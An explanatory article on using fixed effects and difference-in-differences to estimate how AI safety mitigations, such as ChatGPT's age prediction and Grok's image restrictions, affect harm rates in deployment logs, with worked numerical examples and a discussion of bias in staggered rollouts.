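# Estimating the effect of AI safety mitigations from deployment logs with fixed effects and difference-in-differences

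## Uneven safety rollouts and why simple comparisons mislead

Fixed effects and difference-in-differences are related statistical methods, long established in economics, for estimating the effect of a measure that some groups got earlier than others. AI companies routinely produce this kind of data. A company often introduces a safety mitigation (a change meant to reduce harm, such as a filter, a refusal policy, an age restriction or a safer model) in one region, product or customer segment first, and in others months later or never, while its logs record harmful conversations in all of them. Both methods compare each group with its own past, so anything permanently different about Germany, or about business customers, should not affect the comparison.

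Analysts disagree about whether difference-in-differences removes enough of the bias from an uneven rollout. Some would trust the comparison more or less as it stands. Others suspect that harm was already changing differently in different places, and want to model those trends first. Others examine the company's reasons for choosing who got the mitigation first, and some would rather have the company randomise the order.

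### Two rollouts from January 2026

Age prediction in ChatGPT reached some users well before others. In *Our approach to age prediction* (January 20, 2026), OpenAI said it was rolling out a model that estimates whether an account on its consumer plans belongs to someone under 18. Teenagers who stated their age at sign-up already had extra protections, and the model was meant to extend these to teenagers who had not stated it. The model uses how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is active, usage patterns over time and the user's stated age. If OpenAI is unsure about an account, it applies the safer settings, which reduce exposure to graphic violence, depictions of self-harm, sexual or romantic role play, risky viral challenges and content that promotes extreme dieting.

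EU accounts had to wait for age prediction. OpenAI wrote in January that it would arrive there "in the coming weeks to account for regional requirements", but did not specify the requirements. According to the April notes in Better Internet for Kids' *Meeting with OpenAI* (2026), the default to teen settings for accounts of uncertain age was still not available in the EU, but would be soon. OpenAI's undated *A European Youth Safety Blueprint for AI Chatbots* makes the same promise, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list no EU launch between May 7 and October 30.

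On August 18, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version of the chatbot that automatically enrolls users who give an age of 13 to 17 or whom the model estimates to be under 18. Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT for Teens* that the rollout was global and that OpenAI expected to finish it within two weeks. EU accounts therefore probably had age prediction by the start of September, but none of these documents gives an exact date. An outsider comparing the EU with the rest of the world could easily count months with the mitigation as months without it. OpenAI's own logs would show when the mitigation reached EU accounts.

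An account's classification can also change over time. According to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a new prediction can move an account from the adult version to the teen version. An adult can then verify their age through Persona, an outside identity-checking company, which removes the protections and ends the predictions for that account. Accounts also leave the teen version when a verified date of birth shows that the owner has turned 18. The help page lists the general topics a user talks about as one of the prediction signals, which the January post did not list by name. This matters for measurement because the content of a user's conversations then influences whether they get the mitigation, and any harm detector has to analyze that same content.

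The restrictions on Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, came about differently. Users of the social network X can prompt Grok in public threads, where it posts its answers and images. In early January 2026, people were using it on a large scale to undress women and children in photographs. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) cites a 24-hour count by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, who found roughly 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour, compared with an average of 79 at the five other leading sites for such material. Governments threatened bans and opened investigations. On January 9, xAI limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers, saying this would let it hold abusers to account.

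Late on January 14, X's safety team announced two further measures. The Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing for any user, paying or not. X would also geoblock the generation of such images "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal" (quoted in Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). Within a week, Grok had one restriction that differed between free and paying users, one that differed between countries according to their laws, and one that applied to everyone.

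Comparing free with paying users, or countries with and without the block, can mislead here because the groups were not cleanly separated. Kurtenbach (2026) reported in *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* that the Associated Press checked on January 15 and found that free users could still edit images through a button on X and through Grok's own website and app. An analyst who relied on the January 9 announcement would have labelled these users as restricted when many were not. Indonesia had blocked Grok altogether on January 10 and Malaysia on January 11, so a fall in harmful images there might not have resulted from anything xAI did.

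Comparisons also depend on when data collection began. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) draws on 2,039,067 public Grok conversations collected between February 19 and March 27, 2026. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of them, and the images were still retrievable in 50,041. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations as likely abuse, and a human annotator confirmed that in 1,526 of these a user had asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok had complied. That is 3.05% of the conversations with retrievable images, or 2.94% without the 57 in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture. The daily share mostly stayed in the low single digits, with one peak slightly above 6%.

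This is good evidence that the abuse outlasted the January restrictions. It can't show what the restrictions achieved, because the data collection began five weeks after them and there is no earlier period for comparison. Oh found in January that sexualised content made up 85% of the images Grok produced, but that figure is not a comparable baseline for the later 3%. Oh counted sexualised images in general over a single day, while Fontana and colleagues counted only conversations with an explicit request about a real person, confirmed by hand, so an unknown part of the apparent drop comes from the change of definition.

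### The quantity to estimate

A unit is the region, product, customer segment or account whose harm rate an analyst follows over time. A panel is a table of repeated measurements on the same units over several periods. Each cell holds a recorded harm rate, which here is the number of harmful events the platform's detector finds per 100,000 conversations. For age prediction, the units could be countries and the periods months, in which case the mitigation starts once in each country and stays on. The units could also be accounts, in which case the mitigation turns on and off as the predictions change.

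Take a unit *i* in a period *t*. Write Y_it(1) for the harm rate it would have in that period with the mitigation and Y_it(0) for the rate it would have without it. Statisticians call these two numbers potential outcomes, and the effect of the mitigation on that unit in that period is the difference between them:

effect_it = Y_it(1) − Y_it(0)

A negative number means that the mitigation reduced recorded harm. However, no log contains both terms. Once a country has age prediction, OpenAI can observe its harm rate with age prediction but can only guess what the rate would have been without it. Every method for this problem is a way of making that guess, and the methods differ in what they base it on.

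Effects will also vary from unit to unit, so analysts usually estimate the average effect on the treated, which is the mean of Y_it(1) − Y_it(0) over only the units and periods that had the mitigation. This average measures the mitigation's effect where the company used it, and the effect elsewhere may differ. If cutting off free Grok users reduced abuse among free users, that would not show that cutting off subscribers would reduce it by as much. Nolan quotes one victim, Ashley St. Clair, who said that many of the accounts targeting her were already verified.

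Estimates of what the harm rate would have been without a mitigation go wrong mainly because of confounders, which affect both the harm rate and who gets the mitigation when. A time-invariant confounder is a lasting trait of a unit. European law may be one, since it seems to have delayed age prediction in the EU and could plausibly also affect how people there use chatbots. A time-varying confounder changes during the period studied. The wave of abuse on X in January is a very clear example, because it both raised the harm rate and led to the restrictions. The wave might have subsided without the paywall, and a simple comparison of image counts before and after January 9 would attribute that decline to the paywall too.

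### Traits that last and traits that change

Comparing a unit with its own past handles confounders that stay fixed much better than those that change over time. Some traits of a region or segment seem permanent. People in Brazil mostly write in Portuguese, and a detector that misses more harm in Portuguese than in English will probably keep doing so for a while. A region's legal regime also seems stable, as do the differences between business customers and free accounts in who is typing, for what purpose and under whose supervision. Other traits clearly change, such as the mix of users, the misuse campaigns under way and the version of the model that answers.

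Whether a trait counts as fixed depends on the length of the panel. The EU's legal regime can reasonably be treated as fixed in a study that runs from January to July 2026. *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that on August 31 the EU added ChatGPT to the services that face the stricter duties of its Digital Services Act, with four months to comply. Those duties include assessing and reducing risks from illegal content and risks to users' well-being. In a study that runs into 2027, the legal regime therefore changes in only one region, and in a way that should affect harm.

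Product differences between regions can be even shorter-lived. OpenAI's release notes list several features that were not available in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland at launch. One of them, Computer History, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's activity in other apps, launched elsewhere on August 13 and opened to Pro users in those places on August 20. An analyst using monthly data would miss this one-week gap. In July, ChatGPT also returned to WhatsApp in the European Economic Area, which let people there message it without an account. This may well have brought in a different sort of user in the same region where age prediction had not yet launched.

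Whether a comparison can cancel the effect of a model update depends on the choice of unit. OpenAI updated the default ChatGPT model, GPT-5.5 Instant, on May 28 and again on June 24. In August it gave Plus and Pro subscribers an updated GPT-5.6 Sol and made a different model, GPT-5.6 Luna, the default for the Free and Go plans. Changes like these reach all countries at about the same time, so a comparison between countries may cancel their effect. A comparison between subscription plans would not cancel the August change, because Plus and Pro got one model and Free and Go got another. The same August announcement promised Free and Go users unlimited text chats from the following week, which changes the number of conversations used as the denominator and quite possibly what those conversations are about.

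In a panel with only a handful of units, a model update that coincides with a mitigation by accident can distort the estimate as much as a true confounder, whose timing is related to the mitigation's. Mitigations also overlap. An account that age prediction had already moved to safer settings in the spring got a second set of changes in August, when ChatGPT for Teens launched. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the chatbot should no longer use romantic language with these users, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. A study of age prediction that runs through August would measure some mix of the two effects.

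A few people can commit much of the misuse. In Fontana and colleagues' data, 839 users accounted for all the confirmed cases, and the nine most active accounted for 20.3% of them. When a segment's harm rate depends this much on a few users, it can rise or fall sharply for reasons unrelated to any mitigation, such as those users arriving, losing interest or moving to another service.

### A two-segment example

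An invented example shows what all this does to the arithmetic. Suppose a company runs a chatbot for two customer segments. Segment A consists of free consumer accounts and segment B of business accounts. Harm is much more common in A, so the company turns on a new filter there and leaves B alone. The recorded harm rates, per 100,000 conversations, come out like this:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
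| Segment A (filter switched on in between) | 40 | 26 |
| Segment B (no filter) | 10 | 8 |

An analyst who has only the later figures, as a researcher with Grok data from February 2026 onwards would, can compare the segments after the change. Free accounts, which have the filter, have a rate of 26, and business accounts, which don't, have a rate of 8. The filter looks harmful in this comparison only because free accounts were already worse by 30 before the company installed it, which is why the company started with them. The difference is now +18.

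Comparing the two periods within segment A is also misleading, because it attributes the whole change in harm to the filter. Harm fell from 40 to 26, a difference of −14, which makes the filter look successful. Companies like to report results in this form, as OpenAI did with its figure of a 65% reduction, measured in production traffic, for one of its safety updates. But harm also fell in segment B, from 10 to 8, with no filter. Something else was reducing harm generally, perhaps a better model or the end of a fashion for a particular jailbreak. It presumably affected segment A too, in which case the filter accounts for only part of the −14.

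Both errors come from the same missing number. Let *m* be the rate segment A would have had in the second period without the filter, which is the potential outcome that nobody observed. The true effect is 26 − *m*, and the two comparisons break up as follows:

after only: 26 − 8 = (26 − *m*) + (*m* − 8) = +18

before and after: 26 − 40 = (26 − *m*) + (*m* − 40) = −14

In each line, the first bracket is the effect and the second is the error. The after-only comparison is right only if *m* is 8, meaning that free accounts without the filter would have had the same rate of harmful events as business accounts. The before-and-after comparison is right only if *m* is 40, meaning that the rate in segment A would have stayed the same without the filter. Both assumptions are hard to believe. If *m* was 30, the filter prevented 4 harmful events per 100,000 conversations, not 14. If *m* was 24, the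 filter slightly increased the rate of harmful events.

Ten times as many conversations would make the four rates in the table more precise but would bring the company no closer to *m*. The company could improve the after-only comparison by choosing free accounts that resemble business accounts in language, country and hours of use, which would remove some of the gap. But it can match accounts only on traits it has logged, and logs don't record how determined a user is to get around a filter. The before-and-after comparison avoids this problem because it compares segment A with itself, but it ignores whatever else changed over the same period. Segment B provides some information about those other changes, and difference-in-differences uses B's fall of 2 to estimate how A's rate would have changed without the mitigation.

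## The case for comparing each unit with itself

In the two-segment example, subtracting B's change from A's gives −14 − (−2) = −12. This estimates the missing number *m* as 38 and the filter's effect as the fall from 38 to 26.

The main argument for this calculation is that the initial gap of 30 between the segments doesn't affect it. An analyst who compares each unit with its own past doesn't need to know why free accounts were so much worse than business accounts, as long as the reasons stayed the same.

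### The model

Economists usually write the model behind this comparison as

Y_it = a_i + f_t + b·D_it + u_it

Y_it is the recorded harm rate of unit *i* in period *t*. The unit fixed effect a_i is a constant for each unit that absorbs whatever adds the same amount to its harm rate in every period, such as its users' language or the laws they live under. The period constant f_t absorbs whatever changes all units' harm rates equally in a given period, such as a model update that reaches every country on the same day. D_it equals 1 if unit *i* has the mitigation in period *t* and 0 if it doesn't. The analyst wants to estimate b, the change in harm that the mitigation causes. The shock u_it contains everything else that affects one unit in one period, such as a few prolific abusers arriving in Brazil in March.

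Arkhangelsky and Imbens (2024) derive this equation from two assumptions in their survey, *Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data*. The first is that harm without the mitigation would equal a_i + f_t + u_it, where the average shock u_it is the same regardless of which units had the mitigation. The second is that the mitigation changes harm by the same amount, b, in every unit and period. The invented example fits the equation exactly, with a_i equal to 40 for segment A and 10 for segment B, f_t equal to 0 before and −2 after, b equal to −12, and no shocks.

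### How the lasting trait drops out

An analyst can remove a_i by taking first differences, which means subtracting each unit's previous harm rate from its current one. Let *s* be the period before *t*:

Y_it = a_i + f_t + b·D_it + u_it

Y_is = a_i + f_s + b·D_is + u_is

Y_it − Y_is = (f_t − f_s) + b·(D_it − D_is) + (u_it − u_is)

The same a_i stands in both of the upper lines, so it is gone from the last one.

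Subtracting each unit's mean over all periods has the same result. With bars for averages:

Ȳ_i = a_i + f̄ + b·D̄_i + ū_i

Y_it − Ȳ_i = (f_t − f̄) + b·(D_it − D̄_i) + (u_it − ū_i)

The average of a constant is the constant itself, so a_i cancels again. Running an ordinary regression after this subtraction gives exactly the same b as a regression with a separate constant for each unit, as Wooldridge (2021) explains in *Two-Way Fixed Effects, the Two-Way Mundlak Regression, and Difference-in-Differences Estimators*. A two-way fixed effects regression also has a constant for each period, so the equivalent step is to subtract both the unit and period averages and add back the overall average.

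Difference-in-differences subtracts one group's change from the other's. With 1 for the period before and 2 for the period after:

change in A = (f_2 − f_1) + b + (u_A2 − u_A1)

change in B = (f_2 − f_1) + (u_B2 − u_B1)

change in A − change in B = b + (u_A2 − u_A1) − (u_B2 − u_B1)

Taking each segment's change between the two periods removes a_A and a_B, and subtracting B's change from A's also removes f_2 − f_1. This leaves b plus some shocks, which average to zero if they are unrelated to the rollout.

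With two periods, all three methods give the same number if the analyst includes period constants in each. A regression of the two changes, −14 and −2, on whether the segment got the filter has an intercept of −2 and an effect of −12. Subtracting unit and period means leaves 3 and −3 for segment A and −3 and 3 for segment B, and a regression using these figures also gives −12. Without period constants, first differences and unit means both give −14, the same as the before-and-after comparison. Henningsen, Low and colleagues (2025) state both equalities for any two-period panel in *Estimating Causal Effects with Observational Data*.

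With more periods, the methods can disagree. Suppose that in the next month the rate falls to 20 in A and stays at 8 in B. The gap between the segments was 30 before the filter, 18 in its first month and 12 in its second. First differences with period constants use only the month in which the filter came on, so they still give 18 − 30 = −12. The two-way fixed effects regression averages the two later gaps and gives 15 − 30 = −15. Difference-in-differences also gives −15 if the analyst compares the average before with the average after. Arkhangelsky and Imbens show that the last two methods always agree when all treated units start on the same date, but they can differ when units start on different dates.

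If the filter worked better in its second month, −12 is its immediate effect and −15 its average effect over two months, and both are correct. If the estimates differ because of shocks, Henningsen and colleagues recommend first differences when the shocks persist strongly from one period to the next, as they would in a misuse campaign that runs for half a year. They prefer unit means when shocks fade quickly.

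### Parallel trends

The model assumes that the mitigation has the same effect in every unit, which is hard to believe. Difference-in-differences can do without this. What it needs is parallel trends, the assumption that, without the mitigation, average harm would have changed equally in both groups. Write E_A for the average over units that get the mitigation and E_B for the average over units that don't:

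E_A[Y_2(0) − Y_1(0)] = E_B[Y_2(0) − Y_1(0)]

The left side includes a potential outcome that nobody observes, so no log can confirm the assumption.

The average effect on the treated follows in a few lines. *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) gives essentially this derivation:

average effect on the treated = E_A[Y_2(1) − Y_2(0)]

= E_A[Y_2(1) − Y_1(0)] − E_A[Y_2(0) − Y_1(0)]

= E_A[Y_2(1) − Y_1(0)] − E_B[Y_2(0) − Y_1(0)]

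= E_A[Y_2 − Y_1] − E_B[Y_2 − Y_1]

The second line adds and subtracts the treated group's earlier harm rate. The third uses parallel trends to replace the unobserved change in A with the change in B. The last line replaces potential outcomes with logged harm rates, which requires two more assumptions.

One of them, consistency, means that the records correctly show which units had the mitigation. Labelling all free Grok users as restricted from January 9 would have violated it. The other is that the mitigation has no effect before it starts. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020) defines this as the earlier outcome being the same whether or not treatment comes later. If a company announces a restriction a month ahead and some users hurry to make harmful images before it starts, the "before" figure is too high and the restriction looks more effective than it was.

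Any departure from parallel trends biases the estimate by the size of the departure. According to *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025), the effect on the treated equals the difference-in-differences minus the violation, which is the gap between the two groups' changes without the mitigation. Suppose harm on free accounts would have fallen by 10 without the filter, because a jailbreak was becoming less popular there, while harm in the comparison group fell by 2. The violation is −10 − (−2) = −8, so the filter's effect is −12 − (−8) = −4, rather than the estimated −12.

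### Traits nobody has to measure

Defenders value the method mainly because it needs so little information about the units. *Causal inference for data centric engineering* (Graham, 2022) describes the usual alternative, in which the analyst measures the traits that affect both the treatment and the outcome and compares units that share them. This works only if the analyst has measured every confounder that matters, and logs don't record traits such as a user's determination to get around a filter. If such traits stay constant and add a constant amount to harm, they are all part of a_i and cancel, even if nobody at the company has thought of them.

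The trait can also be strongly related to the order of the rollout. In the example, the company started with A because A was worse, so a_i perfectly predicts who got the filter. This ruins a comparison of A with B after the change, but it does not affect the −12, which would be the same if both of A's rates were 500 higher. Starting with the regions where harm is usually highest therefore creates no problem for this method, but reacting to a recent spike does.

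Economists who study farms face the same problem. A skilled manager may adopt a new practice early but would have earned more even without it, and surveys rarely measure skill. Henningsen and colleagues describe this as a standard use of fixed effects. Subtracting a farm's average profit from its profit in each year removes whatever its manager's skill adds every year. They credit this step to a 1961 paper by Yair Mundlak.

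Wooldridge proves that once a regression accounts for units and periods in this way, adding any variable that never changes within a unit does not change b at all. An analyst could add language, legal regime and type of customer without changing the estimate. This is a strength of the method, but it also means that a result that "survived" controls for such traits is no better supported, because it could not have changed.

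### Random effects and Mundlak's unit means

The traditional alternative to fixed effects is the random effects model. It also gives each unit its own a_i, but treats it as a random draw, usually one unrelated to whether the unit gets the mitigation. The model subtracts only a fraction of each unit's mean, so the estimate still relies partly on comparisons between units. If units' traits really are unrelated to rollout, this extra information makes the estimate more precise.

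In the two-segment example they are closely related, and the result depends heavily on what fraction of each unit's mean we subtract. With period constants in the regression, subtracting none of the mean gives +18, the misleading after-only comparison. Subtracting half gives 0, and subtracting all of it gives −12.

Mundlak showed in 1978 that random effects gives the same estimate of b as fixed effects if the analyst adds one variable, each unit's own average of D_it, which is the share of periods in which the unit had the mitigation. Wooldridge extends this to regressions with period constants by also adding each period's average of D_it, so that two variables replace the separate constants for every unit and every period. *The Two-way Mundlak Estimator* shows that random effects and ordinary least squares are equivalent here, so the analyst can use either.

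In the example, segment A had the filter half the time and segment B never had it. The coefficient on the share of time with the filter is 60, so A's share of one half accounts for its initial excess of 30, and the estimate of b is −12. Random effects assumes that traits and rollout are unrelated, in which case the coefficient on the share would be close to zero. A large coefficient therefore suggests that plain random effects is unsuitable, and Wooldridge describes a test based on this idea.

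The relation between the trait and the share of treated periods doesn't have to be a straight line. *Double Machine Learning for Static Panel Models with Fixed Effects* (2023) reports that least squares gives consistent estimates in linear panel models even when the analyst gets the shape of that relation wrong.

Still, Mundlak's result shows that fixed effects use little information about each unit. Arkhangelsky and Imbens (2018) point out in *The Role of the Propensity Score in Fixed Effect Models* that the method adjusts for differences between groups only through each group's average treatment and the averages of any measured covariates. They consider this quite restrictive and propose adjusting for other characteristics of the groups too. Averages are enough if lasting traits add a constant to harm, but may not be if those traits affect harm in some other way.

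### What the comparison cannot estimate

Harm in segment B fell by 2, which is a fifth of its starting level. If whatever reduced it works in proportion, harm in A would also have fallen by a fifth without the filter, from 40 to 32, and the effect of the filter is −6, half the earlier estimate. We can't tell from the four numbers which version is right. *A bracketing relationship between difference-in-differences and lagged-dependent-variable adjustment* (2019) calls it a well-known limitation that parallel trends may hold for an outcome but fail for its logarithm. The choice matters most when units start from very different levels of harm, which is also when people most want to use fixed effects. Subtraction also removes only part of a lasting trait's influence if that influence grows or shrinks over time.

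Subtracting a constant trait also makes its effect impossible to estimate, even when every assumption holds. Henningsen and colleagues note that a regression with a constant for each farm can't measure the effect of being near a city. Similarly, a company can't use its fixed effects regression to learn how much European law or the Portuguese language contributes to its harm rate.

This method also can't evaluate a mitigation that reaches every unit on the same day. D_it then varies only over time, so the regression can't separate its effect from f_t. X's January ban on undressing edits by the Grok account applied to every user, so comparing countries, or free users with paying ones, can't show what the ban achieved.

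If a unit had the mitigation throughout the data, its D_it never changes, so a_i absorbs the mitigation's effect. For example, a panel that starts with the launch of age prediction can't show how much ChatGPT's older protections helped teenagers who had stated their age. Arkhangelsky and Imbens observe that fixed effects don't estimate the average effect for everyone when effects differ between groups and some groups never change status.

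The effect on units that never got the mitigation also stays unknown. Parallel trends is an assumption about harm without the mitigation, and *Generalizing Difference-in-Differences to Non-Canonical Settings* (2024) derives only the effect on the treated from it in this two-group setting. In the example, the −12 can't apply to business accounts, because it would take their rate from 8 to −4. The filter must reduce harm by less in segment B than it did in segment A, but we can't work out how much less from the table. To estimate the effect in B, the company would need an assumption about how harm there would have changed with the filter.

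Specialists are cautious about relying on fixed effects. In their survey, Arkhangelsky and Imbens grant that a fixed effects model with one constant effect may be a good baseline, but they recommend against the current routine use of two-way fixed effects, partly because parallel trends are unlikely to hold for long across many units. Henningsen and colleagues think fixed effects alone can establish a cause in only a few cases. Their example is the effect of weather shocks on harvests, where the treatment is effectively random. Product launches are rarely random in this way.

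### A regional rollout at Change.org

*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a real regional rollout. It studies a tool on the petition site Change.org that drafts a petition from a short description of the cause. The researchers scraped public pages because they had no access to the company's internal data. The tool is not a safety mitigation, but it reached different regions at different times, as many safety mitigations do. The United States, Great Britain and Canada got the full launch in October 2023, and Australia got the tool in late December. Two Change.org employees confirmed the delay, which was due to internal logistics.

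Corpus and colleagues collected 1,517,433 petitions and used 361,635 of them, all in English and from these four countries. The main estimates compare 65 weeks before the tool with the eleven weeks, from October 2 to December 15, when only Australia lacked it. They left out the 26 weeks in between, when Change.org was testing the tool on some users in the three launch countries, because they could not tell which users had it. (Change.org presumably could, which is one advantage of working from a company's own logs.) The regression is the one above, with a constant for each country, a constant for each week and a variable that equals 1 when a country had the tool. The estimates were:

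| Weekly outcome in each country | Estimated effect | Errors clustered by month | Errors clustered by country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length, in words | +53.6 | SE 3.1, p < 0.001 | SE 4.6, p = 0.001 |
| Median reading level, in US school grades | +1.49 | SE 0.16, p < 0.001 | SE 0.06, p < 0.001 |
| Median variety of vocabulary, scale 0 to 1 | +0.049 | SE 0.001, p < 0.001 | SE 0.002, p < 0.001 |
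| Share with a comment within 30 days, in percentage points | −2.5 | SE 1.8, p = 0.19 | SE 1.8, p = 0.26 |
| Share with at least 10 signatures, in percentage points | −5.3 | p = 0.001 | SE 2.0, p = 0.07 |

The tool clearly changed the text of petitions. It lengthened them by 53.6 words, about half the earlier median of 110. It also made them more alike, raising the average similarity between petitions by 0.056 (standard error 0.003) from 0.240, on a scale from −1 to 1. But it did not make petitions more successful. Before the tool, about 35% of petitions got a comment within 30 days and 39% reached ten signatures, and both shares probably fell afterward, if they changed at all.

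The strength of the evidence for a fall in signatures depends on how the standard errors are clustered. Clustering by month allows for shocks that hit all four countries at once, and makes the fall clearly significant. Clustering by country, the level at which Change.org assigned the tool, gives a 95% confidence interval from −11.6 to +1.0, which includes zero. Corpus and colleagues prefer clustering by month because four countries are too few for reliable clustering. That is a fair reason, but it doesn't make the monthly errors right, and "no improvement" is a safer reading than "a decline". The changes in the text are so large that the choice of clustering hardly matters for them.

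The estimate of what would have happened without the tool comes entirely from Australia, which has only 20,243 of the 361,635 petitions. Corpus and colleagues chose Australia because its earlier trends resembled those of the three launch countries, while the trends in New Zealand and India, which also got the tool late, did not. To check that the result didn't depend on Australia alone, they used synthetic control, a method that builds an artificial comparison country as a weighted mix of real ones, with weights chosen so that the mix tracks the treated country before the launch. They ran it separately for the United States, Canada and Great Britain, with Australia, New Zealand and India in the mix. The results were similar to the main estimates in direction and size. This is reassuring, but the check isn't fully independent, because Australia is one of only three countries in the mix. They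 also tried a false launch date a year earlier, in October 2022, and found no significant effects, as one would hope.

Parallel trends can be plausible for one outcome and not for another in the same countries. Corpus and colleagues also asked whether the tool increased the number of petition writers. That number had moved differently in Australia than in the launch countries before the tool was introduced, so they used a forecasting model instead of difference-in-differences and found no clear change. A company could have the same problem with its logs if, say, self-harm content moved in parallel across regions but fraud did not.

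The estimates measure the effect of having access to the tool, and many people with access didn't use it. A classifier built for the study labelled 67.9% of petitions in the launch countries as AI-written in the week of December 11, compared with 27.7% in Australia, where people could still use outside tools such as ChatGPT. The effect on a petition whose author used the tool is therefore probably larger than 53.6 words. Similarly, if some users evade an age restriction, a company would have to decide whether to estimate the overall effect of the policy or its effect on the users it actually restricts.

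The study also compares individuals with themselves, by following 4,611 people who wrote more than one petition. Among those who gained access between their first and second petitions, the share with a comment fell from 40.5% to 35.7%. Second petitions also did somewhat worse among people who had the tool for neither petition, so a fair comparison subtracts that decline. In the study's regression, the remaining difference is −0.090 in log-odds, or about 9% lower odds of a comment, with a standard error of 0.121, so it could easily be zero. Corpus and colleagues nevertheless take the original drop as a sign that access goes with worse outcomes. The same subtraction shows a clear effect on length, with second petitions about 31% longer than they would have been without access.

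## Rollouts at several dates

Corpus and colleagues ended their main comparison shortly before Australia got the petition-writing tool. If they had run the same regression on data through the following spring, it would also have estimated the tool's effect in Australia by comparing Australia with the three launch countries, which had already had the tool for months. That is a poor comparison if the tool's effect in those three countries was still changing.

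Any staggered rollout, in which units get the mitigation at different dates, produces comparisons like this. Arkhangelsky and Imbens note that if all treated units start on the same date, the two-way fixed effects regression gives the average effect on the treated, even when effects differ between units and months. With several start dates, the regression's estimate can be very different from that average.

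### What the regression averages

Goodman-Bacon (2021), in *Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing*, showed that the regression's estimate of b is a weighted average of all the simple difference-in-differences in the data. Each one compares two groups of units across two periods, and only one group's mitigation status changes between the periods. Suppose a company gives some regions a filter early, some late and some never. The regression compares early regions, and separately late regions, with those that never get the filter. It also compares early regions with late ones that don't have the filter yet, and late regions with early ones that already have it. According to Goodman-Bacon's *So You've Been Told to Do My Difference-in-Differences Thing* (2019), every unit serves as a control in some of these comparisons. The decomposition is pure arithmetic and, as *Difference-in-Differences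 for Policy Evaluation* (2022) explains, holds whether or not trends are parallel.

Comparisons of late regions with early ones are risky because the early regions already have the filter. The parallel trends assumption covers only how harm would change without the filter, so an analyst can't use it to predict how harm will change in those regions. *Revisiting Event Study Designs* (Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess, 2021) calls these "forbidden comparisons".

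An invented example with two regions shows the problem. Region A gets a filter at the start of month 2 and region B at the start of month 3. Without the filter, harm in both regions would have fallen by 2 in month 2 and by another 1 in month 3. The filter's effect in A is −4 at first and grows to −10, while its first effect in B is also −4. The recorded harm rates are:

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
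|---|---|---|---|
| Region A (filter from month 2) | 40 | 34 | 27 |
| Region B (filter from month 3) | 30 | 28 | 23 |

Between months 1 and 2, harm fell by 6 in A and by 2 in B, which was still waiting. The difference is −4, the correct effect. Between months 2 and 3, B gets the filter and A serves as the control:

(23 − 28) − (27 − 34) = −5 + 7 = +2

In terms of effects, this is B's first effect minus the change in A's effect:

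−4 − [−10 − (−4)] = −4 − (−6) = +2

The filter seems to have increased harm in B, although all three of its effects are reductions. The calculation treats A's extra improvement of 6 as a general decline in harm that B should have shared.

The regression weights the two comparisons equally and reports (−4 + 2)/2 = −1. The true average of the three effects is −6. Borusyak and colleagues derive a formula for exactly this layout:

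estimate = effect_A2 + ½·effect_B3 − ½·effect_A3

The weights add up to one, but A's effect in month 3 has a weight of −½, so the better the filter works in A that month, the less effective it looks. If that effect had been −13, the regression estimate would have been +0.5.

*Estimating Dynamic Treatment Effects in Event Studies with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Abraham and Sun, 2018) shows that each cell's weight depends on D_it, which is 1 when a unit has the mitigation, minus the value that the unit and period constants predict for it. Region A had the filter in two thirds of the months, both regions had it in month 3, and half of all the cells in the table have it. The prediction for A in month 3 is therefore 2/3 + 1 − 1/2 = 7/6, which is more than 1, so the weight is negative. Negative weights are most likely in the late months of units that started early.

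If every unit has the mitigation by the end of the panel, some effects must get negative weights. Every unit probably had ChatGPT's age prediction once it reached the EU, so a panel that runs through October 2026 would put negative weights on some of the later effects outside the EU.

Adding a region that never gets the filter only partly solves the problem. Suppose region C has rates of 20, 18 and 17. The regression on all three regions gives −4, with no negative weights. However, the weight on A's effect of −10 is now zero, so the estimate does not reflect the filter's improvement.

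### Effects that grow or fade

Goodman-Bacon's conditions for a causal reading of the regression are parallel trends and effects that stay constant over time. Safety mitigations seem unlikely to meet the second. Companies usually adjust a filter after launch to catch what it missed, so its effect may grow over the first few months. The effect may also grow because some users give up after repeated refusals. But users also learn which wordings get through and share them, which makes the effect fade. Age restrictions can weaken without any evasion, as adults verify their age and leave the safer settings.

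In the example, the filter looked weaker than it was because its effect grew over time. A fading effect makes the filter look stronger than it is. If the effect in A starts at −10 and fades to −4, and the first effect in B is −10, the regression gives −13. The true average is −8, and the filter never reduced harm by more than 10.

Borusyak and colleagues found an error of this kind in research on US tax rebates. Households received their rebates in different weeks and spent most of the extra money soon afterward. An earlier study's regression put a large weight on the first week and negative weights on some later ones, which inflated the estimate of total spending. Converted to the measure that economic models use, the original estimates imply that households spent 15.9% to 23.4% of the rebate within a quarter, compared with 7.8% to 11.4% after correction.

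### Three repairs

Econometricians have developed several estimators that leave out the forbidden comparisons. Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, start by defining a separate effect for each group and period, where a group consists of the units that start in the same period *g*:

ATT(g, t) = E[Y_t(1) − Y_t(0) | first treated in period g]

To estimate it, an analyst takes the group's change in harm from the last period before its start, g − 1, to period *t*, and subtracts the change over the same periods in units that never get the mitigation. With region C as the control, the example gives:

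A in month 2: (34 − 40) − (18 − 20) = −4

A in month 3: (27 − 40) − (17 − 20) = −10

B in month 3: (23 − 28) − (17 − 18) = −4

All three are correct. The analyst then chooses how to average them. Averaging by time since launch gives −4 for the first month and −10 for the second, which shows how the effect develops. Averaging by start date can help to show whether the company started where the filter worked best. Here it gives −7 for A and −4 for B, but they differ only because A had the filter for longer.

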